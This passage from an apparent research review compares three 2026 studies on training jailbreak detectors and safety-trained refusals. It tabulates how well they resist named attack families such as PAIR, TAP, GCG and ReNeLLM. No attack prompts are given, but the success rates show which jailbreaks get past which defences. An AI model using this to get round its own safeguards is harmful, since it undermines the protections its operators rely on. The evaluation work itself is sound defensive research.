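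### Varied data compared with other improvements

A direct test would add attack families to the training data one at a time and hold everything else fixed. Three studies from 2026 come closer to this than most, though each has gaps.

Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026), in *GuardNet*, built a detector from three small neural networks. Their first version had an F1 score of 0.46 on a dataset it had not trained on. They tried more varied data, and separately tried stronger regularization, which discourages a network from memorising its training examples:

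| Change | Effect on F1 |
|---|---|
| Adding datasets with more languages, techniques and subtle attacks | +0.41 |
| Stronger regularization, with the same data | +0.05 |
| Removing datasets without suitable licences | −0.16 |
| Training for longer on the remaining data | +0.02 |
| Choosing a better threshold for the final detector | +0.15 |

These figures suggest that new data helped far more than training harder on the old data. But the new datasets added examples as well as variety, and the figures come from more than one test. The threshold result comes from only 50 prompts, written by a language model that may have reproduced public attacks. On the same prompts, a version trained on four additional datasets, chosen to cover more kinds of attack, scored 0.74, down from the previous version's 0.87. With so few prompts, either difference could be partly due to chance.

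The final detector scored 0.71 on a separate test of 200 prompts. Half of those prompts are harmless, so a detector that flagged every prompt would score 0.67. Neves and colleagues, several of whom work for the company developing the detector, argue that varied data and a good threshold matter more than a detector's size. However, Mistral 7B, a much larger general language model, scored 0.83 on the same test.

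The other two studies concern a chatbot's own refusals, so they are only indirect evidence about separate detectors. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, trained language models to summarise the answer they intend to give, check the summary against a safety policy, and only then answer or refuse. The system hides the summary and the check from the user. One version learned from 63,000 examples in the WildJailbreak collection. Another learned from 80,000 examples that also included three more attack types: PAIR, PAP and GPTFuzzer. The table gives the share of Qwen2.5 7B's responses that Llama Guard judged safe:

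| Attack | Original model | Conventional training, 262,000 examples | Answer-then-check, 63,000 examples | Answer-then-check, 80,000 examples and three more attack types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR (one of the added types) | 10.9% | 27.8% | 45.7% | 71.9% |
| TAP (not in training) | 16.9% | 40.6% | 74.4% | 85.6% |
| ReNeLLM (not in training) | 8.6% | 55.0% | 73.8% | 84.7% |
| DeepInception (not in training) | 37.1% | 95.2% | 97.8% | 98.1% |

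Adding three attack types improved the results on TAP and ReNeLLM by 11 points each. With two other automated judges, the gain was also 11 points on TAP but only about 4 on ReNeLLM. The improvement probably doesn't come only from having 17,000 more examples, because Cao and colleagues got similar results with 500 randomly chosen examples and with the full collection. The new attack types may have helped partly because they are related to the ones in the test. The researchers put PAIR, GPTFuzzer, TAP and ReNeLLM in the same broad group.

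The training method mattered more than the extra attack types. On TAP, the model that checked its intended answer did 34 points better than one trained conventionally on over four times as many examples from the same collection. This fits the results of Anthropic's output classifier, which also judges answers. The full version also answered slightly more harmless requests than the original model, so it wasn't simply refusing more often.

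*AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that leaves a language model's weights unchanged and learns to strengthen or weaken the output of a fifth of its attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. With only 15 harmful and 15 harmless training prompts, five language models refused an average of 96.6% of harmful prompts across nine attack types, up from 71.2%. The harmful training prompts were split equally among plain requests, human-written jailbreaks and GCG attacks. The other six types were not in the training data.

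Five of those six belong to the same broad group as GCG, however, so PAIR is the only one without a close relative in training. The results for one of the models, OpenChat 3.5, show the difference:

| Share refused | Before training | 30 training prompts | 120 training prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG (in training) | 35.3% | 94.9% | 98.7% |
| Five relatives of GCG, average | 41.2% | 94.8% | 98.2% |
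| Human-written jailbreaks (in training) | 48.9% | 74.0% | 94.5% |
| PAIR (not in training) | 30.2% | 82.1% | 92.3% |
| Harmless requests that sound harmful | 4.0% | 4.4% | 7.6% |

The model did as well on attacks related to GCG as on GCG itself. More examples of the same three types also raised refusals of PAIR by 10 points. A larger sample of known attacks can therefore help with an unfamiliar one, although here it also made the model refuse more harmless requests. The choice of method also mattered. With the same 30 prompts, an earlier method called ASGuard averaged 79.5% across the five models.

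In another test, Obidov and colleagues trained the models on plain harmful requests and harmless prompts, without any jailbreaks, then tested them against versions of GCG and PAIR that adapted to each trained model. The trained models refused 85.2% of the attacks on average, compared with 59.2% for the original models. This improvement evidently did not require training on varied attacks. But the original models already refused more than half of the attacks, so the training may mostly have strengthened their existing ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A separate detector may start with less of this ability, since WildGuard did clearly worse on jailbreaks when its developers trained it without jailbreak-style prompts.
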